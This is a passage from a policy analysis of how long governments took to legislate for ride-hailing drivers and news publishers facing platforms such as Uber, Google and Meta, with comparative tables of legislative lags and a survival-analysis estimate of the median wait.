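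### Laws the companies could accept

Washington State passed a law in March 2022 with the support of Uber, Lyft and a drivers' organisation linked to the Teamsters union. Drivers remained contractors. Outside Seattle, the law set minimum pay of $1.17 a mile and 34 cents a minute while a passenger is in the car, so a driver must receive at least $18.50 for a ten-mile trip lasting 20 minutes. It also gave drivers paid sick leave and, as the companies wanted, stopped cities from passing further rules.

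Australia's parliament created a category of "employee-like" workers in February 2024. The Fair Work Commission, the national labour tribunal, can set minimum standards for them without making them employees. Since February 2025 drivers have also been able to challenge an unfair removal from an app. Uber had signed a statement of principles with the Transport Workers' Union in 2022 supporting such minimum standards.

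In Britain the change came from a court. Two drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, won their case at an employment tribunal in October 2016, and Uber lost three appeals, the last at the Supreme Court in February 2021. The judges found that the drivers were "workers", a status between employee and contractor that entitles them to the minimum wage and paid holidays. Uber began to provide both in March 2021, but it guaranteed the minimum wage only from the moment a driver accepted a trip, although the court had ruled that time spent logged on and ready to work also counted. Hourly earnings still fell after 2023 for most of the British drivers whose records Binns and colleagues analysed. Parliament has still not legislated on drivers' status, and a large employment act of December 2025 did not address it.

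The British case partly supports Culpepper and Thelen's expectation about courts, because Londoners' petition to save Uber could not influence the judges as it might have influenced a mayor. California's judges were also willing to rule against Uber, but there the company could take the issue to the voters.

In Washington, in Australia, and in California in 2025, ride-hailing companies accepted laws that raised drivers' pay or bargaining power but left them outside ordinary employment. The companies fought hardest against AB 5, which would have made drivers employees. Company strategy may therefore affect which correction drivers get more than when they get it.

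### What Chile's law did to pay, hours and jobs

Chile approved its Platform Work Law in March 2022, and it took effect that September. The law lets platforms hire drivers as employees or as "independent platform workers". Independent workers have the right to bargain collectively and to disconnect for twelve hours in every 24, and platforms must pay them at least 120 per cent of the minimum wage for the time they spend on trips. Platforms must also check that these workers are registered with the tax authorities. Before the law, about four in five platform workers were informal, which for a contractor means unregistered.

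Bamieh, Dolado and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Regulating Platform Work*, used Chile's official labour-force survey, which has identified platform workers since 2020. They compared about 2,070 survey responses from platform drivers and couriers with about 28,700 from other low-skilled transport workers, from 2020 to 2024, using a method called difference-in-differences. If informality had fallen by 3 percentage points among other transport workers and by 11 among platform workers, for example, the method would attribute the extra 8 points to the law. This is valid only if the two groups would have followed similar paths without the law, and the study found no sign that their paths had diverged before it.

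| Outcome for platform workers | Change after the law, relative to other transport workers |
|---|---|
| Informal workers | down 8.2 percentage points |
| Registered contractors | up 8.0 points |
| Employees | no significant change |
| Social security coverage | up 4.5 points, weak evidence |
| Hourly income | down about 1%, not significant |
| Weekly hours | up about 3%, not significant |
| Share earning below the legal minimum | up 7.8 points, not significant |
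| Union membership | no significant change |

The law moved some drivers into formal work, but the study found no rise in pay. Its income figures come from only 426 responses by platform workers, and their margin of error runs from a fall of about 14 per cent to a rise of about 14 per cent, so the study could easily have missed a modest gain or loss. The evidence on enforcement is more informative, since around a third of informal platform workers earned less than the minimum after the reform. Drivers still paid for their own fuel and repairs, and the minimum did not cover waiting time.

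The number of platform jobs fell around the time of the law, began to recover in 2023 and passed its earlier level by the end of 2024. This trend has no comparison group, so it cannot show whether the law reduced the number of jobs. The paper's economic model implies that the platforms' expected profits fell by 10 per cent, but this figure is inferred from the shift to registered contractors, not measured from company accounts.

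### Company strategy or real disagreement?

The companies' main defence is that drivers do not want to be employees. The law firm Proskauer's *Castellanos v. State of Cal* (2024) puts drivers' support for Proposition 22 at 87 per cent. Even if that figure is right, it counts every driver equally, regardless of hours worked. If 70 of 100 drivers work 8 hours a week and the other 30 work 45, those 30 supply 1,350 of the 1,910 hours, or 71 per cent. A large majority could sincerely prefer to stay contractors while most of the work came from people with much more to gain from a minimum wage.

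Committed drivers disagree too. The Teamsters' affiliate in Washington accepted contractor status in exchange for higher pay, while unions in California went to court to end that status. Aere (2026), in *California Uber, Lyft drivers set to form union*, found that some San Diego drivers did not support the new union, although it does not change their contractor status.

Much of the argument depends on whether drivers could keep their flexible hours as employees. AB 5 did not require fixed shifts. But a company that had to pay for waiting time would probably limit who could log on at quiet hours, so drivers who fit trips around another job have reason to worry. The company decides how strict those limits are, though, and during a campaign it can describe them to drivers in the most alarming terms.

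Disagreement among drivers helps explain why Chile, Washington and Australia all stopped short of classifying drivers as employees, but not the delaying tactics in the Kraków courts or Uber's failure to comply with AB 5 while it was in force. In California, the companies probably turned a genuine division among drivers into a public vote that drivers opposed to Proposition 22 could not afford to fight on equal terms.

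### The dates

The launch is Uber's arrival in the jurisdiction, which for the EU means Paris. Poland is missing because its law did not concern pay.

| Jurisdiction | Launch | First inquiry or bill | Enactment | First effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 5 | mid-2010 | early 2016 | September 2019 | January 2020, reversed that December |
| California, AB 1340 | mid-2010 | early 2016 | October 2025 | January 2026 (right to bargain) |
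| Washington State | August 2011 | early 2017 | March 2022 | January 2023 |
| Chile | about 2014 | early 2019 | March 2022 | September 2022 |
| Australia | October 2012 | 2016 or 2017 | February 2024 | February 2025 |
| European Union | December 2011 | February 2021 | October 2024 | about December 2026, in four states |
| United Kingdom | mid-2012 | October 2016 | none | none (court ruling, February 2021) |

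In years, to early December 2026 for the open case:

| Jurisdiction | Launch to law | Inquiry to law | Law to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 5 | 9.3 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| California, AB 1340 | 15.3 | 9.7 | 0.2 |
| Washington State | 10.6 | about 5 | 0.8 |
| Chile | about 8 | about 3 | 0.5 |
| Australia | 11.3 | 6 to 7 | 1.0 |
| European Union | 12.9 | 3.6 | about 2 (four states); more than 2 (23 states) |
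| United Kingdom | more than 14 | more than 10 | none |

If obstruction by companies were the main cause of the delay, most of the wait should come after the first inquiry or bill. It did in Australia, and in Washington the wait divided about evenly. But in California before AB 5, in Chile and in the EU, more than half of the wait came before any official body had taken up drivers' pay. Olson's theory would predict this for thousands of drivers who rarely meet. Good early pay may also have contributed, because Uber subsidised fares heavily to attract drivers, who had less to complain about until the subsidies shrank. The companies' influence is clearest in the six years between California's two laws.

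Some of these dates are debatable. Uber's first Californian drivers were licensed chauffeurs, so the count could instead start in 2012, when Lyft began letting people drive their own cars. That would cut the lag for AB 5 to about seven years. The EU's inquiry date is the start of the Commission's formal consultation with unions and employers, but the Commission had already issued guidance on the employment status of platform workers in June 2016. Counting from then would raise the EU's inquiry-to-law lag to 8.4 years, and most of the wait would then fall after officials had taken up the subject.

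## News payments: does a quick law last?

News publishers have most of the political advantages that Uber's drivers lacked. They are few, each stands to gain a great deal from a law, they have old and well-funded trade associations, and politicians care what they print. On Olson's theory they should get laws quickly, and some did. Germany took nine months to turn a ministry's draft into a statute in 2013. But Google never paid under that statute, and it closed Google News in Spain within weeks of the Spanish parliament passing a similar one. Australia had to write a second law in 2026 because Meta had found a way to avoid the first.

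### What a link is worth

Google and Facebook show people headlines, photographs and a line or two from articles that publishers paid to produce, and sell advertising that appears to the same people. Some readers learn enough from these extracts that they never click. A single newspaper can do little about this, because if it withholds its articles, readers will see a competitor's instead. The advertising that used to pay for newsrooms has also moved online. In Canada, Google and Facebook took nearly three-quarters of the C$18.4 billion spent on online advertising in 2024, according to Canadian Heritage's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing for the culture minister.

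Many economists reply that a link benefits the publisher, because it brings readers who may subscribe or see the publisher's own advertisements. A publisher that disagrees can block Google with a line of code. Silva, who ran Google's Australian business at the time, estimated that the visits were worth more than twenty times what Google earned from news searches there. In the winter of 2024–25 Google also tested how much news is worth to its own business by hiding European publishers' pages from 1 per cent of its users in eight countries. It reported that those people searched 0.8 per cent less and that its advertising revenue did not change. Google had an interest in the result. A public and permanent removal might also cost it more, because users who knew that news was missing could switch to another search engine in protest.

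Both sides can be right, because an exchange may help both parties and still divide the gain unevenly. The division depends on what each would lose by walking away. If a newspaper would lose a large part of its readers and Google would lose almost nothing, the price of a link in a free negotiation will be close to zero, however good the journalism is. So a law that tries to raise the price has to make the platform lose more if it walks away.

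### Germany, Spain and the European right

In March 2013 the German parliament gave publishers an exclusive right over the use of their articles in search results for a year after publication, except for single words and very short extracts. A group of publishers, including Axel Springer, owner of the tabloid *Bild*, demanded payment through a collecting society. In October 2014 Google announced that it would show only headlines for members of the group that did not let it use their material for free.

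For two weeks, Axel Springer refused Google a free licence for four of its sites. Visits to those sites from Google searches fell by almost 40 per cent and visits from Google News by almost 80 per cent, and the company then granted the licence. Economists can cite this as evidence of how much publishers gain from links, and publishers as evidence that even Europe's largest newspaper group could not bargain with Google. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that German courts could not apply the law because the government had not notified the European Commission of the draft.

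In late 2014, Spain's parliament gave publishers a right to payment for extracts that they could not waive, so no paper could undercut the others by offering its extracts free. Google News carried no advertising, and Google closed the Spanish edition that December, before the law took effect. The economists Joan Calzada and Ricard Gil later estimated that the closure cut daily visits to Spanish news sites by between 8 and 14 per cent, with larger losses at smaller sites. The edition returned in 2022, after Spain replaced the rule with one that let each publisher negotiate for itself.

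The European Union's version came in April 2019, as Article 15 of the directive that also led to Belgium's right for performers. It gives press publishers a two-year exclusive right over how online services use their articles, but leaves links and very short extracts free. France adopted it first, and Google again dropped extracts for publishers that wanted money. This time the competition authority ordered Google to negotiate in good faith in 2020, then fined it €500 million in 2021 for disobeying and another €250 million in 2024. By then Google had signed agreements covering some 450 French publications. The copyright law alone would probably have failed as the German one did, but the fines made refusal expensive.

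Italy's version of Article 15 includes more of this pressure. A platform must negotiate, hand over data, and keep publishers' articles as visible as before while the talks last. If the talks fail, the communications regulator, AGCOM, can set fair compensation. It takes the platform's advertising revenue from the publisher's articles, subtracts what the publisher earns from the visits the platform sends, and awards up to 70 per cent of the remainder. If a platform earned €10 million from a newspaper's articles and the newspaper earned €4 million from the resulting visits, the newspaper could receive up to €4.2 million. A newspaper that earned more from the visits than the platform earned from its articles would presumably get nothing, so the method accounts for the economists' objection.

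Meta challenged these rules, and the Court of Justice ruled on them in May 2026 (*Meta*, C-797/23). According to Wolters Kluwer's *EU copyright law roundup* (2026), national governments may require negotiation and disclosure and let a regulator set benchmarks, but they may not reduce the publishers' exclusive right to only a claim for money. The judges also held that a platform may choose not to use press articles, and that a state cannot make it pay if it does not use them. Italy can therefore largely keep its rules for platforms that use press articles, but a platform that stops using them owes nothing under Article 15.

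### How Australia's code worked

Australia's code grew out of the ACCC's inquiry into digital platforms. The government first asked the platforms and publishers to agree on a voluntary code, then told the ACCC to draft a compulsory one. Under the law that Parliament passed in February 2021, a dispute would go through four steps:

1. The Treasurer designates a platform, after considering whether it has much more bargaining power than news businesses and whether it already contributes enough through private deals.
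2. A registered news business asks the platform to negotiate, and both must do so in good faith.
3. If talks and then mediation fail, each side submits one final offer to a panel of arbitrators.
4. The panel chooses one of the two offers, and the chosen sum binds both sides. It may adjust an offer only if both would seriously harm the public interest.

The last two steps are called final-offer arbitration, a method that American baseball uses for players' salaries. The panel must choose one of the two offers, which rewards moderation, whereas an ordinary arbitrator may split the difference and so reward extreme demands. Suppose the panel thinks a newspaper's articles are worth A$18 million a year to the platform. The platform offers A$10 million and the newspaper asks for A$30 million. The platform's offer is closer to A$18 million, so the newspaper gets A$10 million. If it had asked for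 A$24 million, it would have won. The newspaper wins when the panel's figure is above the midpoint of the two offers. Neither side knows that figure in advance, so both have a reason to move towards a sensible number, and many will settle before the panel sits.

The Treasurer never designated a platform, so no panel sat. In January 2021 Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from Australia. On 18 February Facebook blocked all news there, along with the pages of some charities and health departments. Five days later it agreed to restore the news pages after the government offered amendments, and the Senate passed the amended bill the next day (SBS, *Landmark media bargaining code passes the Senate following new Facebook deal*, 2021). One amendment required the Treasurer to take existing deals into account before designating a platform, which gave both companies a reason to sign deals.

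The Centre for Media Transition (2026) at the University of Technology Sydney counted 30 to 40 news businesses that got deals. Rod Sims, who chaired the ACCC at the time, estimated the deals' total value at more than A$200 million a year. But the platforms chose whom to pay. Facebook turned down SBS, a public broadcaster, and The Conversation, which publishes articles by academics. Neither could take Facebook to arbitration because the government had not designated Facebook under the law.

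Most of Meta's deals lasted three years, and in March 2024 the company announced that it would not renew them. The Treasurer could then have designated Meta, but the code's bargaining duties applied only to platforms that carried news, so Meta could have avoided them by blocking news, as it was already doing in Canada. The government did not designate it. Daniel Mulino, the assistant treasurer, later conceded that under the code the platforms "could walk away without many consequences" (Australian Government, *Press conference, Canberra*).

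### A charge that leaving does not avoid

The government announced its remedy, the News Bargaining Incentive, in December 2024. It published draft legislation in April 2026, and Parliament passed the legislation on 20 August. According to the ATO's notice, *News bargaining incentive*, the start date is 27 August and the charge applies from the 2025–26 financial year.

The charge falls on corporate groups that earn more than A$250 million a year from digital advertising in Australia and run either a social network with more than 5 million monthly users there or a search engine with more than 10 million. The charge does not cover search services that rely mainly on large language models. Meta, Google, TikTok and LinkedIn meet the tests. They owe the charge even if they carry no news, as Stan (2026) explained in *Meta, Google, TikTok, and LinkedIn now face an Australian news law*.

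The rate in the legislation as passed is 2.75 per cent of advertising revenue, according to the law firm JWS's summary, *Changes to Australia's news media bargaining laws* (2026). Stan and several other journalists gave it as 2.5 per cent, the figure in the government's proposal of early August. Fahey's *Australia passes law to levy tech giants that fail to pay* (2026) traces the rate from 2.25 per cent in the April draft to 2.5 and then 2.75. The first increase made up for a narrower base. In an interview published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Mulino explained that the charge would now apply only to advertising revenue, the part of the business that uses news. *Coalition secures stronger deal for Australian journalism*, a statement by the opposition senator Henderson, credits the conservative opposition with the second increase.

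A platform can reduce its charge by paying publishers directly. Each dollar it pays a large news business takes A$1.50 off the charge, and each dollar it pays a small or medium-sized one takes off A$2. To qualify, the platform must have deals with at least eight separate news groups, and no group can account for more than a quarter of the charge.

A platform with A$1 billion of Australian advertising revenue would face a charge of A$27.5 million. The table shows four things it could do, with amounts in millions of Australian dollars.

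| Deals signed | Paid to publishers | Offset | Charge left | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Four large publishers at 3 each, four small at 1 each | 16.0 | 26.0 | 1.5 | 17.5 |
| Four large publishers at 3 each, three small at 1 each | 15.0 | 0 | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| One large publisher at 10, seven small at 0.1 each | 10.7 | 8.3 | 19.2 | 29.9 |

In the second row, the large deals offset A$18 million and the small ones A$8 million. A platform that leaves out one small publisher, as in the third row, saves A$1 million but loses the whole offset, so the eighth publisher it asks is in a strong position. In the fourth row, the limit on any one group cuts the offset for the A$10 million deal from A$15 million to A$6.9 million. The tax treatment also favours deals, because a platform can deduct them from its taxable profit, but not the charge.

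The levy also removes a platform's incentive to avoid payment by dropping news. Under the 2021 code, a platform could avoid the cost of deals by removing news, so it had a reason to do so whenever the deals cost more than it earned from carrying news. If the platform in the example earned A$5 million a year from news and its deals cost A$16 million, it would remove news. Under the levy, it owes the charge whether or not it carries news. It does better to sign deals whenever they reduce the charge by more than they cost, regardless of how much it earns from news.

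If a platform signs nothing, the government keeps none of the money. A tenth goes to grants, half for the Australian Associated Press, the national newswire, and half for very small news organisations (UTS, 2026). News businesses share the rest according to how many journalists they employ, with extra weight for small, regional and minority-community newsrooms. They would share A$24.75 million of the A$27.5 million. If they employed 2,500 journalists (an invented figure), all weighted equally, a paper with 100 would receive A$990,000.

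Publishers as a whole would therefore get more money if the platforms refused to deal. Mulino said so in another interview published by the Australian Treasury, adding that refusing would cost a platform 50 per cent more. Large publishers may still prefer deals, since they can negotiate more than they would get from the charge based on their share of journalists, but small ones have a reason to prefer the charge. When the draft required only four deals, the UTS centre warned that a platform could satisfy the law while leaving out most of the businesses paid under the old code. Requiring eight deals is better, but that is still far below 30.

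The economists' objection is stronger against the levy than against the code. Arbitrators could at least consider the value of the readers that a platform sent to a newspaper. The levy is the same whether a platform sends publishers millions of readers or none, so it is hard to describe as a price for links. It is closer to an industry tax that funds journalism, with a discount for companies that pay publishers directly. Supporters can defend it as a tax, since a country may want reporters even if nobody can say what a link is worth. But then it is less obvious why four advertising companies should pay instead of taxpayers in general.

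### Canada's law and the trade talks

Canadian publishers began lobbying in 2017, and Parliament passed the Online News Act in June 2023. The Act borrowed final-offer arbitration from Australia but left less to a minister's discretion. Any platform above certain thresholds had to bargain with news businesses unless the broadcasting regulator, the CRTC, exempted it for having made adequate deals. In August 2023 Meta blocked news for all Canadian users of Facebook and Instagram. A year later the Media Ecosystem Observatory, a Canadian research group, found that news outlets had lost 85 per cent of their engagement on the two platforms.

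Google also threatened to remove news, but in November 2023 it agreed to pay C$100 million a year, adjusted for inflation. Officials had estimated that their draft rules would cost it about C$172 million a year. The CRTC later exempted Google for five years. The non-profit Canadian Journalism Collective distributes the money. In the first year it paid more than C$96 million to 459 news businesses, according to Canadian Heritage, an average of about C$210,000 each.

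It is uncertain whether publishers are better off overall. Michael Geist, an Ottawa law professor and critic of the Act, cites an auditor's report in which some recipients complained that they had earned more when their articles still appeared on social networks that have since dropped news (*From Making Web Giants Pay to Paying Media Giants*, 2026). He adds that the collective paid out C$60 million before anyone had verified the claims, and has been trying to recover some of it. The number of recipients who complained is unknown, so the complaints do not show that the average publisher lost money. They do suggest that the Act took income from some publishers that relied on Facebook, while Google's money went mainly to those with many journalists. Geist also notes that the 2026 federal budget relies much more on taxpayers, with about half a billion dollars in tax credits for journalists'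 wages.

The Act's future now partly depends on trade talks. The US trade representative has listed the Act as an irritant in the review of the North American trade agreement. In early November 2026 Meta's Canadian policy director, Rachel Curran, told Politico that the dispute would "very likely" end as part of the talks, and that Meta hoped to restore news by the end of the year. Heer (2026), in *Meta Pressures Canadian Government to Modify or Lift Online News Act*, thought the interview was meant to put pressure on the government, which had already dropped a tax on digital services in 2025.

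Two weeks later Politico reported, citing an unnamed official, that the government and Meta had been close to an agreement. MediaPolicy.ca's *Rumours of demise swirl for the Online News Act* (2026) sets out the rumoured terms. Meta would restore news and be exempted from the Act without paying for links. It would also look for Canadian publishers willing to license articles for its AI products, and pay the salaries of two administrators at the collective. Meta would choose the publishers, much as it chose whom to pay before 2023. The blog, which opposes such a deal, stresses that the account rests on that one source.

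The matter was still unsettled in early December. The trade talks had broken down on 21 August, when Prime Minister Mark Carney rejected the American terms, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The public got there first. Carney got there later* (2026). In November the culture minister, Marc Miller, refused to discuss any conversations with Meta, according to The Canadian Press' *Minister says discussions with Meta 'confidential' following reports of possible deal* (2026). Unifor's *Standing up for the Online News Act* (2026), an open letter of 2 December from a large union that represents media workers, still urged him to reject any deal worth less than Google's C$100 million a year. The outcome also matters to Google, whose own exemption expires in 2029 and which would find it hard to justify paying C$100 million if Meta paid nothing.

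### Did influence bring speed, and did speed cost durability?

Once officials took up their complaint, publishers usually waited less time for a law than other claimants in the same country. In Australia, publishers waited just over three years from inquiry to law, while drivers waited six or seven. In the EU, however, publishers, app developers and drivers all waited between three and four years, so the type of claimant seems to make little difference there.

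The publishers' influence is easier to see in the content of the laws. On 3 August 2026 the Australian government proposed that no single publisher should account for more than a sixth of a platform's charge. The press objected, and Mediaweek's *Labor retreats on tech levy after media backlash* describes the result. When Parliament voted, 17 days after the proposal, the limit was a quarter. In the example above, the higher limit raises the largest useful deal with one big publisher from about A$3.1 million to A$4.6 million. But the minimum number of deals also rose from six to eight, which helps smaller publishers.

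American publishers are just as organised, but they have no federal law. The Journalism Competition and Preservation Act, which would let them bargain together without breaking competition law, was first introduced in the House in March 2018. A Senate committee approved a version in 2022, but leaders dropped a plan to attach it to a defence bill that December, after Meta threatened to remove news from Facebook. California legislators gave up a similar bill in 2024 in return for a fund to which Google and the state would both contribute. This is consistent with Olson's theory, because the platforms are even more concentrated than the publishers. They are also American employers with large lobbying budgets in Washington, whereas in Australia and Canada they were foreign companies.

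It is harder to say whether speed made the laws fragile. The two quickest, Germany's and Spain's, both failed. Haste may explain why the German law ended as it did, since a slower government might have remembered to notify the Commission. But Google would have refused to pay even if the government had notified the Commission.

Legislators had warning that a platform might block news. Facebook did so in Australia a week before Parliament passed the code, and Canada's Parliament legislated two years later. Drafters in both countries seem to have thought that no platform would block news for long. They were right about Google, which uses news in answering almost any question, but wrong about Meta, which could drop news and lose very few users. The EU's rule took longer to write than Canada's and still lets a platform stop carrying news without paying.

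The design of a law therefore seems to have mattered more than the time spent writing it. Platforms that could avoid a law without losing much did so, or threatened to and got a discount. Australia wrote a law without that weakness only after Meta refused to renew its deals with publishers, and doing so took another two and a half years, so some of the time it seemed to save in 2021 was spent later.

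The levy has a different weakness, which is that the United States may retaliate. The White House has called it "foreign extortion", according to AdNews' *News Bargaining Incentive passes parliament* (2026). In *Australia's Final News Bargaining Tax Revisions Fail to Address Fundamental Concerns* (2026), the American trade group CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, objects to the rising number of deals that a platform must sign, among other things. Meta can no longer escape the levy by removing news, but an Australian government could still give it up in exchange for lower tariffs, as Canada gave up its digital services tax. The opposition voted for the levy, which may make it harder to drop.

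### The dates

The table gives the launch as a range, from Google News's first editions in 2002 and 2003 to the end of 2008, the start of the decade of rapid growth that the ACCC described. Australia has two rows because the second law replaced much of what the first had lost.

| Jurisdiction | Launch | First inquiry or bill | Enactment | First effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2003 to 2008 | June 2012 | March 2013 | August 2013 on paper; Google never paid |
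| European Union | 2003 to 2008 | March 2016 | April 2019 | October 2019, in France |
| Australia, code | 2003 to 2008 | December 2017 | February 2021 | 2021 (private deals) |
| Australia, levy | 2003 to 2008 | December 2017 | August 2026 | 27 August 2026 (charge in force) |
| Canada | 2003 to 2008 | February 2021 | June 2023 | December 2023; first payments in 2025 |
| United States | 2002 to 2008 | March 2018 | none | none |

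In years, to early December 2026 for the open case:

| Jurisdiction | Launch to law | Inquiry to law | Law to effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 4 to 10 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| European Union | 10 to 16 | 3.1 | 0.5 |
| Australia, code | 12 to 18 | 3.2 | under 1 |
| Australia, levy | 18 to 23 | 8.7 | under 0.1 |
| Canada | 14 to 20 | 2.3 | 0.5 |
| United States | 18 to 24 so far | more than 8 | none |

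Canada's inquiry date is the date of a Senate bill on payment for news. Counting instead from February 2016, when a House of Commons committee began to study the decline of local media, would raise the lag to 7.3 years. Germany's governing parties promised a publishers' right in their coalition agreement of October 2009, nearly three years before the ministry produced a draft. If that promise counts as the start, Germany took 3.4 years, about as long as Australia and the EU.

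## The lags side by side: what the base rates are

The four cases include twenty waits, one for each group of claimants in each jurisdiction. Fifteen had ended in a law by early December 2026. California's drivers and Australia's publishers each got a second law, but the table measures the wait until the first. The last column shows whether a court, an electorate or a legislature has since overturned or replaced a law's main provision, and ignores minor amendments.

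All lags are in years, and a plus sign means the wait is continuing. Nobody can date the arrival of the news model precisely, so each figure for publishers is the middle of a range, followed by the full range in brackets.

| Claimants | Launch to law | Inquiry to law | Law to effect | Does the law still stand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers, Germany | 7 (4 to 10) | 0.8 | 0.4, on paper | No, unenforceable since 2019 |
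| Drivers, Chile | 8 | 3 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Drivers, California | 9.3 | 3.6 | 0.3 | No, reversed by voters in 2020; second law in 2025 |
| Drivers, Washington State | 10.6 | 5 | 0.8 | Yes |
| Performers, Belgium | 10.6 | 5.8 | 0.1, on paper | Yes, but under challenge in the EU's court |
| Drivers, Australia | 11.3 | 6.5 | 1.0 | Yes |
| Developers, South Korea | 11.8 | 1 | under 0.1 | Yes |
| Drivers, EU | 12.9 | 3.6 | 2, in four states | Yes |
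| Publishers, EU | 13 (10 to 16) | 3.1 | 0.5 | Yes |
| Developers, EU | 14.2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Publishers, Australia | 15 (12 to 18) | 3.2 | under 1 | In part; second law in 2026 |
| Developers, UK | 15.9 | 5.7 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Developers, Japan | 15.9 | 5.4 | 1.5 | Yes |
| Songwriters, US | 16.9 | 12.3 | 2.2 | Yes |
| Publishers, Canada | 17 (14 to 20) | 2.3 | 0.5 | Yes, but at risk in trade talks |
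| Drivers, UK | 14.4+ | 10.2+ | none | No law |
| Developers, US | 18.4+ | 7.5+ | none | No law |
| Publishers, US | 21+ (18 to 24) | 8.7+ | none | No law |
| Performers, UK | 22.6+ | 6.2+ | none | No law |
| Performers, US | 25+ | 5.2+ | none | No law |

The last lag is by far the shortest. Half of the fifteen laws had some effect within about ten months, and all of them did within two and a quarter years. But an "effect" here can be a duty that nobody has enforced yet, and many of the laws have not been shown to have brought the claimants any money.

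### Why finished cases make the wait look short

The fifteen completed lags from launch to law average 12.6 years. That figure is too low because it leaves out the five groups that are still waiting. They have already waited 20.3 years on average, and four of them have waited longer than any group that got a law.

Including recent revenue models also lowers the average lag. Uber reached Chile in about 2014, so the lag there cannot yet exceed 13 years. If a parliament takes 20 years to help its drivers, its lag cannot appear in any table until the 2030s, while the shorter lags of quicker parliaments are already included.

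The average lag for finished cases can rise when a legislature acts. If Congress passed a law for American performers tomorrow, their 25-year wait would count as finished and raise the average to 13.4 years. Counting the open cases at the time they have waited so far gives an average of 14.5 years for all twenty, which is a minimum.

### The chance of still waiting

Medical researchers have the same difficulty when a trial ends and some patients are still alive. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003), a guide for cancer researchers, explains the usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier estimate. A surviving patient counts for as long as doctors know the patient was alive, then leaves the calculation without counting as a death. Here a law takes the place of a death, and an open case counts for as long as its claimants have waited.

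The estimate gives S(t), the probability that claimants are still without a law t years after the launch:

S(t) = the product of (1 − d ÷ n) over every moment up to t at which a law passed

In this formula, d is the number of laws passed at that moment and n is the number of cases still open just before it. Germany's law came first, after 7 years, when all twenty cases were open, so the probability of still waiting fell to 1 − 1/20, or 0.95. Chile's came after 8 years, with nineteen cases open, so the probability fell to 0.95 × (1 − 1/19), or 0.90. The remaining steps work the same way.

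| Years since launch | Laws passed (d) | Open just before (n) | 1 − d ÷ n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.0 | 1 | 20 | 19/20 | 0.95 |
| 8.0 | 1 | 19 | 18/19 | 0.90 |
| 9.3 | 1 | 18 | 17/18 | 0.85 |
| 10.6 | 2 | 17 | 15/17 | 0.75 |
| 11.3 | 1 | 15 | 14/15 | 0.70 |
| 11.8 | 1 | 14 | 13/14 | 0.65 |
| 12.9 | 1 | 13 | 12/13 | 0.60 |
| 13.0 | 1 | 12 | 11/12 | 0.55 |
| 14.2 | 1 | 11 | 10/11 | 0.50 |
| 15.0 | 1 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.44 |
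| 15.9 | 2 | 8 | 6/8 | 0.33 |
| 16.9 | 1 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.28 |
| 17.0 | 1 | 5 | 4/5 | 0.22 |

The estimated median wait, the time when S(t) reaches 0.5, is 14.2 years, so half of the claimants wait longer. Because the next law came at 15 years, the data allow nothing more exact than "between 14 and 15 years."

Between 14.2 and 15 years, n falls from eleven to nine, although only one law passed. Britain's drivers account for the other drop. They have waited 14.4 years so far and their outcome after that is unknown, so they leave n without adding to d.

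The estimates at the lower end of the table are weak. The last value, 0.22, is based on five cases, and a law in any one of the remaining four would change it considerably. Clark and colleagues warn that the margin of error is often wide in this part of the curve.

The method also assumes that a case that drops out is as likely to get a law later as the cases that remain, which is doubtful here. Britain's Supreme Court gave drivers a minimum wage in 2021, which removed much of the reason for a statute. British performers have their voluntary package, and American developers have a court order. These three groups may be less likely to get a law than others that have waited as long, so the curve probably falls too fast after 14 years.

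### A yearly rate, and why it misleads

A single yearly rate is easier to remember than a curve. The fifteen finished cases took 189.4 years in total, and the five open ones have lasted 101.4 years so far. Fifteen laws in those 290.8 years is a rate of 5.2 per cent a year.

This figure assumes that a legislature is as likely to act in the second year after a launch as in the fifteenth. The twenty cases don't fit that assumption. At 5.2 per cent a year, about 41 per cent of the claimant groups, or eight of the twenty, would have had a law within ten years, but only three did. Of the seventeen groups still waiting after ten years, twelve had a law by the end of year 17, compared with about five at the constant rate.

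It also doesn't account for when the laws passed. Fourteen of the fifteen passed between October 2018 and October 2024. Before then, the groups had waited a combined total of about 200 years and won one law, Germany's, a rate of 0.5 per cent a year. During those six years the rate was about 18 per cent a year. Since October 2024 the five remaining groups have waited another ten years combined without success, although California and Australia have passed their second laws. Even at 18 per cent a year, ten years of waiting would produce no law about one time in six, so it is too early to say that the faster rate has ended.

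Much of the variation in the table's first column follows from this clustering. If most laws come in the same six years, a model that arrived in 2001 will have a long lag and one that arrived in 2014 a short one, whatever the claimants did. The 5.2 per cent figure averages a long period with few laws and a short one with many, so a forecaster who uses it has to decide which period the future will resemble.

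### Moving the start and the finish

The answer so far depends on measuring each lag from the launch of the revenue model to the passage of a law. Other start and end points are just as reasonable.

The median lag for all twenty cases falls to 12.9 years if the news model arrived at the end of 2008, the latest date in its range, and rises to 15.9 years if it arrived in 2002 or 2003, the earliest.

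The streaming lags could be measured from Spotify's arrival instead of the opening of the first small subscription service. This would change only three of the twenty lags, because the others already start with Apple, Uber or Google, but it would shorten the American songwriters' wait by almost ten years. The median would become 13 years.

Counting from the first inquiry or bill makes a much greater difference, giving a median of five years. Several inquiry dates are debatable. The median is 5.7 years using the earliest date in each of those cases and 3.6 using the latest.

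The end date of a lag can also change, because a law may pass and then fail. If only laws that lasted count, California's drivers waited until 2025. Germany's publishers never got a lasting national law, and they leave the count in 2019, when they gained an EU-wide right. On this count, the median lag rises to 15.3 years.

The strictest test is whether a law brought the claimants money, and only seven cases clearly pass it:

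- drivers in Washington State, who have had minimum pay since January 2023
- publishers in the EU, where Google began to sign French deals around 2021
- publishers in Australia, paid from 2021, though Meta's deals have since lapsed
- developers in Japan, whose share of a sale rose in December 2025
- developers in the EU, where Apple's standard rate fell in October 2026
- publishers in Canada, paid from 2025
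- songwriters in the United States, paid from April 2021

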